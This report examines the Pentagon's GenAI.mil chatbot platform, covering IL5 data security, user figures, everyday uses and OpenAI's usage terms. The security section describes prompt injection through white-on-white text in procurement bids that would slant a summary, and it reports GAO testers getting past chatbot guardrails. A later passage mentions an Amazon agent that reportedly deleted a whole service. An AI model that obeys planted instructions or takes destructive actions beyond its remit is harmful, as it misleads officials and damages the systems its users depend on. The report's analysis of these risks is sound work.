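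How long the system keeps her list is the least clear part, because neither OpenAI in February nor the department in August gave a retention period. DISA requires the supplier to hand over the department's data when a contract ends and make any remaining copies unrecoverable, but that could be years away. Projects are meant to hold files and conversations for months, so quick deletion by default seems unlikely.

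If a user pastes a Secret document into the chatbot, DISA treats it as a data spill, which the user's office and the supplier must both deal with at once. For a product like ChatGPT Mil, the supplier must let the department delete a single file or record and destroy the key that decrypts it. Without the key, copies on disks and in backups are unreadable, so nobody has to track down every machine that held one. This only works if the supplier uses many keys, because destroying a shared key would also make other people's files unreadable.

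Her prompt does not train the public ChatGPT, and this is the best-supported of the promises. A model does not change when it answers a question, so to train on her list, OpenAI would have to copy it out of the government environment and feed it into a separate training process. DISA's rules forbid a supplier to use the department's data for anything outside the contract. OpenAI's promise covers only its "public or commercial models", which does not rule out training a model for the government alone. Fortune (2026) described the promise more broadly, saying OpenAI will not use the data to train its models at all. Even the narrower promise covers what worried most staff, that their work would turn up in a product anyone can use.

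### What IL5 doesn't cover

An IL5 approval concerns the environment around the model. It is meant to keep data confidential, prevent unauthorised changes and keep the service available. A system can meet all three aims and still give false answers. DISA also warns that following its settings will not make a system "100 percent secure".

Hidden instructions are a bigger problem for chatbots than for most software. A language model receives the user's request and the attached document as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text. A company bidding for a contract could write "rank this bid first" in white type on a white page, where the model would process it but the contracting officer wouldn't see it. OpenAI suggested reviewing procurement documents as one use for ChatGPT Mil, and outsiders write many of those documents.

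Isolation leaves the model few ways to send the conversation to an outside address, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. But isolation doesn't prevent such an instruction from slanting a summary, which can do harm inside the network. Ordinary security scans are unlikely to catch the instruction because it is a normal sentence with no malicious code.

Harmless prompts can also reveal a secret when combined. One sailor asks for help with a leave roster, another rewords a fuel order, and a third drafts a request for a berth in a foreign port. Someone who read all three might work out when a ship will sail and where it is going. For this reason, American classification rules have long let officials classify a collection of facts that are individually unclassified. A chatbot that the whole department uses gathers many such facts in one place.

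DISA's remedy for data spills doesn't fit this case well, because no single file is secret and it's unclear which key to destroy. Limiting how much any one person can read and keeping data only briefly would help more. The missing retention period is therefore a security issue as well as a privacy one.

IL5 also does not govern what the model will help someone do. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). The results matter less for GenAI.mil than the headline suggests, because an outsider can't open the site without an access card. The relevant danger is a malicious staff member who already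 has access to sensitive files and can ask the model to help interpret them.

SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, asked after the launch whether military versions of chatbots differ from commercial ones or "simply inherit the same underlying model risks behind a government login page". The article was mainly about Grok, but the question also applies to ChatGPT Mil. Judging by DISA's guide, the military versions mostly inherit those risks. The login page and separate machines protect the data well, but they don't change how the model behaves.

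### Early objections and the replies

Staff began asking about security within days of GenAI.mil's opening in December 2025. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who runs the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much, including planning details, internal emails and tactics, to get a better answer. He has a commercial interest, because his company builds AI for troops who can't count on a cloud connection. But several service members and officials shared his concern, and also asked whether the companies would train on their questions. Some said that without very clear guidance on logging and retention, the site could become a new way to expose information by accident.

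The Pentagon office in charge of GenAI.mil did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions before the article appeared. In the launch announcement, the department had written that "security is paramount" and that all tools on the site were certified for CUI and IL5. That reasonably addresses the fear that outsiders might break in, but it leaves unclear who inside the department can read staff prompts, and for how long. Google and later OpenAI did answer the question about training, and made similar promises.

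The complaint about Gemini's stored web pages was mainly about accuracy, but using stored pages also affects security. A live web search can send words from a sensitive prompt to outside servers, which a stored copy avoids. Stored pages can still contain hidden instructions, though, so it matters who chooses them. A Google representative told DefenseScoop that the site uses retrieval-augmented generation across several kinds of media and pointed to a document on how the company curates its index, but did not answer the specific questions. Curation makes it harder for an attacker to plant a page. The official who made the complaint had already acknowledged that Google probably favoured authoritative sources, but still objected to using web material by default.

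The department's claim that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search sounds more like a live connection than a stored copy. If the connection is live, staff would need to know what part of a prompt leaves the government environment. The official's description of stored pages is more specific and fits better with DISA's rules on internet access, so it is probably more accurate.

Objections continued after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that putting corporate AI into the military's daily work was eroding discipline. The best counterargument is that many staff were already using chatbots. Some troops told DefenseScoop that they had done administrative work with public versions before GenAI.mil, and one official worried that this had leaked sensitive data to the companies. An IL5 system is a clear improvement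 for those people, but it creates a new risk for anyone who had never pasted a work document into a chatbot before Hegseth's order. That risk is still much smaller than it would be with the public ChatGPT.

DISA gives suppliers one hour to report an incident once their security staff have judged it reportable. The first report can be incomplete, since DISA would rather have a few important facts at once than a full account later. The reports go to the government's cyber defenders, so the public may not hear about a breach quickly.

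## What the figure of 1.1 million users counts

The figure of 1.1 million users predates the ChatGPT announcement by a week. On 2 February 2026, a Pentagon official told a reporter that GenAI.mil had drawn "1.1 million unique users", according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. All of them had used Gemini, then the only model on the site. In its release of 9 February, the Department of War said only that the site had "surpassed one million unique users", but Breaking Defense used the more exact number in its ChatGPT story that day.

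Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, gave an earlier total of roughly 800,000, probably in January, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon’s Generative AI Push is ‘Game-Changing,’ Official Says*.

Officials have given at least eight more figures since February. Some come from written statements: a May press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, a June notice from the CDAO (2026) about moving a policy search engine to the site, and the Department of War's August release on Grok. Others come from remarks at public events, including Glassman's, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, and one by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who launched the site, reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2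 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the largest figure and attributes it to the Pentagon's top AI officer, presumably Cameron Stanley. In the table, quotation marks show an official's own words, and the rest is the reporter's wording or a paraphrase.

| Date (2026) | Who gave the figure | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Unnamed Pentagon official | "1.1 million unique users" | DefenseScoop |
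| 9 February | Press release on ChatGPT | "surpassed one million unique users" | Department of War |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman | more than 1.2 million discrete users | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | Press release on classified networks | "Over 1.3 million Department personnel have used the platform" | DefenseScoop |
| 12 June | Emil Michael | 1.5 million people "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Notice on policy search | "Over 1.6 million Department personnel have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO |
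| 30 June (reported 2 July) | Cameron Stanley | almost 1.7 million users | Kelley |
| 31 August | Press release on Grok | "onboarded over 1.7 million unique users" | Department of War |
| 22 September | James Mazol | 1.7 million of 3 million "have used GenAI.mil" | Harper |
| Reported 24 September | The Pentagon's top AI officer | more than 2 million users in one week | Graham |

The department does not appear to have published a newer total since September.

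The February figure is 37% of the 3 million staff the department usually cites, or 31% of the 3.5 million that Michael mentioned in June. By the end of August, the share was 57% of the lower total or 49% of the higher one. The share of current staff is probably a little lower, because the count presumably still includes people who used the site and then left the department. It may also include Coast Guard personnel, who don't belong to the department.

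### Unique, weekly and daily users

A unique user is a person counted once, however often they use the site. Weekly users are the people who used it in a given week, and daily users are those who used it on a given day.

Suppose an office has ten people. Two use Gemini every working day, three use it once a week, and five tried it in December and never returned. The office has ten unique users, five weekly users, and two or three users on a typical day. The count of unique users would stay at ten even if nobody used Gemini again.

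GenAI.mil can probably count people more accurately than most websites because its users log in with their access cards. A public site often has to guess whether a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. It's less clear what someone has to do to count as a GenAI.mil user. Most of the official statements refer to people who have "used" the site, but the August release refers to people it has "onboarded", which might mean only that they logged in.

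### Fast growth, then a plateau

GenAI.mil gained an average of 20,000 users a day in its first 55 days, to 2 February. Over the next 130 days, to 12 June, it gained another 400,000, or about 3,100 a day. Some slowdown was inevitable because the department had told its whole workforce about the site at once, and each person counts as a new user only once.

Growth after February was uneven, though. The site added about 100,000 people between 2 February and 23 April, or about 1,250 a day. In the next 61 days it added about 400,000, or more than 6,500 a day. The totals are rounded, so these rates are rough, but rounding probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Some people might have joined because the Navy had given its commands until 30 April to move to GenAI.mil, or because the CDAO had begun releasing agents for staff to use earlier that month.

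Then the count almost stopped rising. It was nearly 1.7 million on 30 June and still about 1.7 million on 22 September, so perhaps 150,000 people at most joined in those twelve weeks, and possibly far fewer. ChatGPT and Grok were on the site for the last three of those weeks. If the September total was up to date, they brought few new users to the site. Many existing users may have switched to them, but the department has not published separate figures for the three models, so nobody outside it knows how many people use ChatGPT Mil.

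### Whether 1.5 million people use it every day

Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, took Michael's June remark literally and reported 1.5 million daily users. That would mean nearly everyone who had ever opened the site was using it every day. The running total of people who had ever used it was 1.3 million on 1 May and 1.6 million on 23 June. Michael's 1.5 million falls between those two figures, so he was almost certainly giving that total and describing it loosely.

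According to the 1 May release, 1.3 million people had sent "tens of millions of prompts", or messages to the chatbot, since the launch 143 days earlier. If that means between 20 million and 90 million, the average user had sent between 15 and 70, well under one a day.

CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported on 22 May that Michael's office had posted more exact figures on LinkedIn, with more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each. Many of those users had joined partway through. If they joined at a steady pace between the official totals, the average user sent about one prompt every three days. The office also counted 6.9 million uploaded documents, about five per user, and 870,000 sessions with agents. Even if the prompt total excludes the agent sessions, there are too few of them to change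 the average much.

If staff sent all 57 million prompts on working days, they sent about half a million a day. The site therefore could not have averaged more than about half a million users per working day, even if each sent only one prompt. Most people need several prompts to get something useful out of a chatbot, and at five per person the average would be about 100,000 users a day. Use may have been rising, but for 1.5 million people to be using the site every day by 12 June, daily users would have had to triple in three weeks, even from half a million.

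The CDAO's *Organization* page lists a 2026 milestone that is harder to reconcile with the other figures: GenAI.mil reached "1 million unique active users with nearly 40 million prompts entered". The site had passed a million users by 2 February. If staff had also entered nearly 40 million prompts by then, they were sending about 700,000 a day in the first eight weeks but only about 150,000 a day from then until late May.

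The undated entry seems to combine a user milestone from the winter with a prompt count from the spring. At an even pace, the site would have reached 40 million prompts in early April. Use could also have fallen that steeply, since many people try a new tool and drop it, but that seems less likely. The CDAO also doesn't explain what makes a user "active".

Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave a more believable estimate of daily use in September. Harper reports that he said about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had tried the site were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" for their jobs. That is 29% of those who had tried it and 17% of all staff. He introduced the number with "I would say", so it may be an impression rather than a measurement.

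If half a million people each sent five prompts per working day, the total would be 2.5 million a day, five times the average up to May. Use could have grown that much by September, especially if the heaviest users had come to rely on the tool, but officials have not published a newer prompt count to confirm this. If the same 29% share had applied in February, about 320,000 of the 1.1 million would have been regular users. Judging by the prompt figures, the real number was probably lower.

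### More than 2 million users in one week

Graham's figure is hard to reconcile with the others. A site can't have more unique users in one week than it has had since it launched, and Mazol had put that total at 1.7 million at most two days earlier.

Mazol may have been repeating the total from the August release. In that case, 300,000 or more people could have joined after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. But 2 million different people could have used the site in one week only if almost everyone who had ever tried it also came back that week. That's very unlikely, since Mazol estimated that fewer than a third of users were regulars.

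A better guess is that the figure adds up each day's users over a week, so someone who logs in from Monday to Friday counts five times. Half a million power users logging in on four or five days would alone produce 2 million to 2.5 million. Counting a person once for each model they used would also inflate the total. In either case, the number of different people was well below 2 million, and the figure doesn't belong in the same series as the others.

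### The starting point of 80,000

Michael compared his figure of 1.5 million users with 80,000 AI users in December, which makes the increase look almost nineteenfold. The 80,000 can't include everyone who had used the department's older chatbots, since NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 people.

Mazol also used the figure of 80,000, but for January 2025, when President Trump's second term began. That is closer to the truth but probably still too low, because NIPRGPT had passed that number months earlier. The officials may have been using an old NIPRGPT count, or they may have meant people who used the older tools regularly. If they meant regular users, the fair comparison is with Mazol's half a million power users, which is about six times as many. The number of people who had tried GenAI.mil by June was slightly more than double the number who had tried NIPRGPT.

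GenAI.mil still grew much faster, passing 700,000 users in less than two months, while NIPRGPT took a year and a half to reach that number. NIPRGPT's closure helped, because it left its users looking for a replacement. If all 700,000 had moved to GenAI.mil by 2 February, they would have made up 64% of its 1.1 million users. The real share was smaller, since some must have left the department or lost interest, but a good part of the early growth probably came from people switching chatbots rather than trying one at work for the first time.

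### What an order does to the count

An order like Hegseth's raises the number of unique users more than any other measure of use, because a sergeant who opens Gemini once to satisfy a supervisor counts as much as a contracting officer who uses it all day. The Navy's own mandate added to the pressure to use the platform.

Glassman told DefenseScoop that the department's leaders were "cattle-driving, as we say, everything in GenAI.mil", and he told the audience at the April event that staff were "pressurized to use it". The second remark may have been as much about workload as about orders, since people covering for colleagues who have left may turn to a chatbot without being told to. He had just described how the department had lost good people through its deferred resignation programme, while the war with Iran was giving those who remained more to do.

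The order also can't have been very strict. Eight weeks after Hegseth gave it, nearly two-thirds of the staff had not used the site, and more than 40% still hadn't by the end of August. If so many people could ignore the order, many of those who did log in were probably at least curious.

Michael sees the growth as evidence of real demand. He said staff already used AI in their private lives and knew what it could do, but didn't know where to find it at work or what the rules allowed, and that they used it once the department provided it. He also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was still a waiting list. That is about 3% of the users at the time, and a waiting list partly depends on how many places there are. But signing up for a course takes more effort than logging in, so people who do it are more likely to be interested, unless their supervisors sent them.

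NIPRGPT supports Michael's view better than his own baseline does. Its popularity weakens his claim that AI "just wasn't available at work", but it also shows that a large part of the workforce wanted to try a chatbot before Hegseth ordered anyone to.

Mazol's power users are also hard to explain by the order alone, since someone who only wants to comply has little reason to come back every day. The department could test this by publishing how many of the people who logged in during December were still using the site three or six months later. It should be able to count them from access-card logins, but it has not released the number.

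Glassman doubted that everyone would ever use GenAI.mil, because the department employs many mechanics and other people who don't spend their days at a computer. He called the user count "an interesting indicator" but said he cared more about the efficiencies that came from using the platform.

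## What personnel use the platform for, and whether it helps

Staff have described many uses for GenAI.mil, and senior officials have described large time savings. But the department doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the same work done with and without the platform, so the evidence for the efficiencies Glassman wants is mostly anecdotal. Nearly all the anecdotes date from before 31 August 2026, so they are about Gemini, not ChatGPT.

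### Mostly paperwork

A little over a week after the launch, troops and officials told DefenseScoop that they were using Gemini for award packages, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and written orders. A reservist used it to help produce 60-day training plans. An infantry corporal used it to write entire standard operating procedures, which set out how a unit does a routine job. He drafted an outline, told the model what content he wanted and what the procedure had to achieve, and found that the model covered points he hadn't considered. He said the work had earned him a lot of praise.

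The corporal's method probably worked largely because he already knew the job and could tell a useful addition from an invented one. He also said that proofreading and fact-checking were crucial. Someone who asks for a procedure they have never carried out will get text that sounds just as confident, but they are much less likely to spot a mistake.

Later lists of uses look similar. In March, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), by Google's head of federal business, listed first drafts of white papers and acquisition frameworks, summaries of long documents, and briefing material for leaders. An Army contracting officer at Fort Hood used the platform to speed up contract support, according to a photo caption in DefenseScoop. Emil Michael gave writing a job description as an example of a "very simple" use. In most of these tasks, staff put information they already have into a set form, which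 language models do well.

Performance reviews and awards are more delicate because they affect people's careers. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, argued in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that some subordinates would rather have no feedback than feedback from a chatbot, even if it were accurate. He also thought that a leader who uses AI mainly for personnel matters makes personnel seem like a low priority.

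But Burke's own stories suggest that the old way wasn't very personal either. His first award for a change of station arrived two years late and was plainly another officer's award with his name put in. He also cites a 2015 study that found many leaders skipped the quarterly counselling they owed their subordinates and made up the dates. A chatbot draft is an improvement on that if a supervisor has added true details and corrected it. However, award boards may learn less from the quality of the writing once everyone's package reads well.

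### Policy search moves to the platform

In June the CDAO added a more specialised use, searching defence policy. It closed GAMECHANGER, a separate search engine for more than 50,000 policy documents, on 26 June and gave users a trial version inside GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini.

According to the CDAO, GAMECHANGER, the old search engine, often cut research from months to hours. That doesn't show what staff gained from the move. In another version of the notice, Cameron Stanley gave a more modest reason for it, saying that a site open to every employee would simplify access and help bring in new users.

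The move could also improve accuracy, because a chatbot that answers from a known set of policy documents avoids some of the problems officials complained about in December, when Gemini drew on stored web pages by default. But a chatbot summarizes a regulation instead of sending people to it, as a search engine does, and many will read only the summary. The summary may also be based on an outdated version of the policy.

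### How staff build an agent

On 10 March, Google added a tool called Agent Designer to Gemini on GenAI.mil. Users describe the assistant they want in ordinary language, and the tool guides them through the choices and builds it. They can give the assistant standing instructions, reference documents and ready-made prompts.

An awards clerk could give an agent the award regulation and a few good past citations, and instruct it to ask for dates and never invent an achievement. A supervisor could then type in the facts and get a draft in roughly the right format, without the clerk having to explain the rules again.

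Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, or staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. An anonymous official described both in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Other agents turn sensitive unclassified images into memos or analyse financial data, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

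Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, reviewed GenAI.mil's agents in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* and found that they worked largely as customisable chatbots. At least in their first months, they did much less by themselves than the software usually called an "agent", which might answer emails or change a program. Schaeffer set up an agent that wrote a news brief every morning, but it couldn't email the brief to him or his team. It could use public sources and files he uploaded, but not his inbox or SharePoint, where many offices keep their shared documents. To share an agent, he had to add colleagues one at a time.

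These limits also make the agents safer. Breaking Defense describes an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a whole software service to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that can only write text for its user can't do that. It can still put a false statement in a report, but a person can catch the error before anyone acts on it.

### What 100,000 agents amount to

By mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool arrived, staff had built more than 103,000 agents. Glassman said on 23 April that this had taken two weeks. He may have been counting from the day the CDAO began releasing its own agents, or speaking imprecisely. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One, says users built over 40,000 agents in the first week and have deployed more than half a million since the launch.

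The count does show that the tool is easy to use and that many people were curious about it. There was about one agent for every 12 people who had used the site by then. Probably fewer than one in 12 users had built one, since anyone experimenting is likely to make several.

The number of agents is much weaker evidence of how useful they are. Building one can take a few minutes, and an abandoned test presumably counts as much as an agent that a whole headquarters relies on. The number of sessions is more informative. A session is one use of one agent by one person, and the official reported 1.1 million by mid-April, or about 11 per agent. Since a popular agent can have thousands of sessions in a week, most of the others must have had far fewer than 11.

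The same official put the current rate at about 180,000 sessions a week. The average was higher, at more than 220,000 a week, based on 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks, so use had probably fallen since the first rush, as is normal for a new tool. In May, CDO Magazine reported 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than the earlier 1.1 million, though a running total can't go down. Either the department counted differently or it was using older data.

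The department has not published how many agents are still in use after three months, or how long the same tasks took before staff had agents. It would need to know both to find out whether agents help.

### Reports to Congress

The officials' favourite example is the report to Congress. Every year Congress orders the department to report on subjects ranging from missile defence on Guam to risk in its purchasing. The number of new requirements for written reports and briefings rose from 513 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,429 in 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022).

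In June, Michael imagined an employee who has to write one of these reports every year. The employee loads all the papers into the system and has it draft a report "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time", and the job takes five hours. Michael did not name a report or explain where the two numbers came from, so they are best read as an illustration.

Glassman's story is about an actual report, though he didn't say which one. He said at a conference in April that a team had lost people but still owed Congress a report, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. DefenseScoop reported that the team came back about a week later and called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years". TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* wrongly attributes Glassman's instruction to Michael, so one official appears to have told both stories.

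In Glassman's story, the people who wrote the report also judged it. They know the subject and had earlier reports to compare it with, but they were reporting back to the senior official who had told them to use the tool. Glassman didn't say whether anyone in Congress agreed with them. The timing also differs from Michael's example, since two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, far more than five, although the team may have had other work.

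#### What the five hours leave out

Using a chatbot to write a draft in an afternoon doesn't shorten the other steps in the process GAO describes. The legislative affairs office first finds each requirement in the law or in a committee's report and assigns it to the right part of the department, which in 2022 could take three to six months. Officials in one part of the department said they typically disputed between a quarter and half of the requirements they received. Once the responsible office has written the report, it goes around the department for review and signatures.

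Someone also has to check the draft by tracing each figure to its source, making sure the report answers the question Congress asked, and looking for omissions. In an annual report, the model may carry over last year's numbers or promises that no longer hold, and the checker has to know the programme well to notice.

Checking a report with 200 factual statements would take about 17 hours at five minutes per statement, or 50 hours at 15 minutes. Adding Michael's five hours of drafting brings the total to between 22 and 55 hours. That would still be an excellent result compared with 200 hours, if that figure is right. But it depends on the office doing the checking, and an office that turned to the chatbot because it was short of people will be tempted to skip it.

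The possible time saving is also small for the department. Even if every one of the 1,429 new requirements in 2020 had led to a 200-hour report, and AI had saved 195 hours on each, the total would be about 279,000 hours, or the work of some 134 full-time employees out of a staff of about 3 million. The reports matter more as an example of what AI could do for the rest of the department's paperwork.

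#### Who answers for a mistake

Breaking Defense points out that agents "draft" rather than "write" because a person is supposed to review the text before submitting it. TechRadar says that staff remain responsible for what they share. An official's signature on a report to Congress presumably has the same force whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft.

Using a chatbot to draft reports could make it unclear who is responsible for their accuracy. An analyst who writes a report without one has thought about every sentence. With a chatbot's draft, the analyst may assume that reviewers will catch any errors, while the reviewers assume that the analyst wrote the text and knows it is right. An office could prevent this by having one named person confirm that they have checked every figure against its source. Neither Michael nor Glassman mentioned such a rule or said whether the department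 tells Congress when AI has drafted a report.

#### What Congress gains and loses

Congress could get its reports sooner, and could get some that a short-staffed office might not otherwise have finished. Glassman's team had shrunk, so without a model it may have had to rush its report. A model can also make a badly organised report easier to read.

A less visible drawback is that staff may miss problems they would have found by writing the report themselves, which requires them to look closely at their own programme. If they only load the papers into the platform and correct its draft, they may not notice that two of the papers disagree or that nobody collected the data Congress asked for. A polished draft can also make it harder to notice that the evidence is weak.

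According to TechRadar, Michael also thinks these reports are repetitive and only a handful of people read them. If that's true of a report, it would be better for Congress to stop requesting it than for the department to automate it. Faster drafting may instead lead Congress to request more reports, because each one seems to take only five hours.

The department already has a rough way to test Michael's claim. Since 2011, its reports have had to show on the front cover what they cost to prepare, so anyone could compare the 2025 and 2026 editions of the same annual report. GAO found that the estimate leaves out department-wide review, where extra checking might show up, and its accuracy depends on what each office enters. But a fall from 200 hours to five would be large enough to see even in poor data.

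### Complaints from people who use it

The reservist who made training plans in December found them acceptable but generic. The plans left out doctrinal terms and contained some low-quality filler, which he called "AI slop". The missing terms matter because military doctrine gives ordinary words exact meanings. For example, to "seize" a bridge is to take it by force, while to "secure" it is to protect it from loss or damage, so a model that swaps the two words to vary the wording changes the task. An agent with the right manual attached should do better, and staff have been able to build one since March.

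Burke, who uses ChatGPT heavily, thinks a chatbot can take a product from nothing to 70% finished in seconds. He finds it most valuable for completing a product that is already 95% finished, but that takes effort and knowledge of the subject. This fits the other accounts, such as the corporal's. He began with an outline and knew what he wanted. A beginner who accepts the first answer gets a product that is only 70% finished.

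Some personnel worried that troops would never learn to write or do administrative tasks on their own. It is too early to tell whether they were right, and no one seems to be measuring it. The risk is probably greatest for junior staff, because a new sergeant learns to judge drafts partly by writing bad ones. A colonel who has written a hundred evaluations can already judge a draft quickly.

Other complaints concerned features that are routine in commercial products. When Schaeffer tested the site, it couldn't produce a spreadsheet file, so a user who wanted survey results in Excel had to copy the text and build the table by hand. Its document generator failed regularly, especially with tables and fonts. The site also couldn't draw on a user's earlier conversations. These faults are small, but working around them uses up the time the model saves. ChatGPT Mil's projects feature, which arrived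 in August, might solve the problem with earlier conversations for people who choose ChatGPT Mil.

#### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

In September, an official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent (2026) that 20 minutes at home was enough for work that would take four hours on government systems (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official gave three reasons: GenAI.mil had no API access, it wasn't available inside the inbox, and "I can't build agents."

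In the last reason, the official most likely meant agents in the usual sense, which can open files, send messages and work through a task across several programs. Taken literally, the reason looks wrong, since staff had built hundreds of thousands of agents by June. The other two complaints support this reading. An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software use another directly, and inbox access would let an agent read and answer email. Schaeffer had found earlier that GenAI.mil's agents couldn't do such things. He also wrote that the department had recently released an API but it often failed to connect, so the official may not have had access to it or may have given up on it.

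The figure of twelve times faster is one official's estimate, and the official did not describe the tasks. Because it compares two sets of tools, GenAI.mil could still be saving this person time over having no AI, even if the figure is right. The remark therefore doesn't refute Michael's claim, but it suggests that connections to email, files and other software matter at least as much as which model the department buys. Those connections are missing partly for security reasons, because an agent with access to an inbox could leak its contents.

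Another official in the same article was much keener and said, "I'll use it for anything I can." This official now refuses to see staff about a product they haven't run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. The rule may well work as training, but it also means the department's usage figures include some people who would have finished sooner without the tool.

### Training catches up slowly

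The lack of training was one of the main complaints in launch week. By June, people were asking for more training than the department could supply, with 50,000 sign-ups and a waiting list. Google runs regular sessions and office hours with the CDAO.

The CDAO also set up a GenAI.mil Task Force under two captains, Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Anthony McHugh of the Air Force. It places technical experts in operational units, including the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, to work on the units' daily tasks (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). In July its members taught Pacific Fleet sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. This work comes closest to the guidance the Air Force enlisted leader requested in December on using the tool in specific workflows, but a small team can visit only a few units.

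Everyone else has had to choose between an optional course and learning by trying. According to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026), the department was still creating "very basic" but required AI training in December 2026, a year after Hegseth ordered the whole workforce to use the site. Burke had preferred optional courses, with promotion points for junior troops who finish them, because many students sleep through mandatory ones. He has a point, but the people who most need training are those who don't know that chatbots make things up, and an optional course doesn't reach them.

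### What evidence there is

Mazol's estimate of half a million regular users is evidence that staff find the platform useful. But people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and they seldom see the time a colleague later spends fixing the result.

Michael says the department does case studies of how people use the platform and spreads the good ideas. That is a sensible way to find uses, but studying selected successes doesn't reveal how often the tool fails. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the CDAO, has said that a test team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work that involves AI. The team's results don't appear to be public. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that another Pentagon office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled only three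 of its ten posts by February.

The US Army War College has tested the quality of AI answers more formally, by giving commercial models a version of the oral exam its students take at the end of their course. No faculty member failed any of the models. This is good evidence that the models can discuss military strategy at a senior level, but it doesn't show how the versions on GenAI.mil perform or whether they save personnel time when writing memos.

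Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, cites analysts who found that AI saved workers up to an hour a day but raised productivity little or not at all, because too few people used it. She also cites a survey by the software company WalkMe, in which more than half of workers said they had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks. These surveys and estimates are weaker evidence than a trial comparing the speed and quality of work by similar staff with and without the tool.

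Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compares measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs and Microsoft Word. He is probably right about the department as a whole, where too much else is changing at once, including the loss of staff and the war with Iran. But his argument doesn't apply to measuring the gains on a single task in a few dozen offices. In his January memo, Hegseth had told the CDAO to measure how AI systems affect missions.

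The waiting list for training would have made it easy to test fairly what the training adds. The department could have filled the places by lottery, then given the people who took the course and the people still waiting the same award package or policy summary to write, timed them, and had experienced staff grade the results without knowing who wrote which. To measure the effect of the platform itself, it could have asked a randomly chosen group of them to do the task without AI.

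## What OpenAI allows the military to do with its models

In its February post, OpenAI wrote that the models on GenAI.mil have safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". Neither OpenAI nor the department appears to have published the contract for the site, so this phrase is the best public evidence of what staff may do with ChatGPT Mil. The phrase seems to allow any lawful use, which would include helping to plan an attack. OpenAI has published narrower limits for a separate agreement on classified networks, but its critics doubt that those limits prohibit much that the law doesn't already.

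### Where the term came from

A month before OpenAI's post, Hegseth ordered the department to buy AI on these terms. In the Department of War's January strategy, he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. OpenAI's wording is so close to the order's that the company probably took it from the order or from a draft contract based on it.

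A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may not do with its product. Companies write these policies mainly for the public, and a rule against helping anyone hurt people makes little sense for an army. The department also argues that it should be able to use AI products as it likes. Defense One (2026) explains that under Hegseth's term, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a stricter one for machines.

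### What "lawful" still rules out

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whether an officer or a program picks the target. People argue most about two uses, autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and the main rules limiting them vary widely in strength.

| Rule | What it limits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Nobody, short of amending the Constitution, though courts decide how it applies |
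| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence, especially inside the United States | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act (1878) | Use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | How intelligence agencies collect and keep information about Americans | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | How the department develops, tests and uses autonomous weapons | The department |

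The department can rewrite only the last of these, the directive, by itself. The directive matters most for autonomous weapons because no federal statute bans them, but it doesn't ban them either. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires the department to test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, such as one that shoots down a salvo of missiles aimed at a base while an operator supervises.

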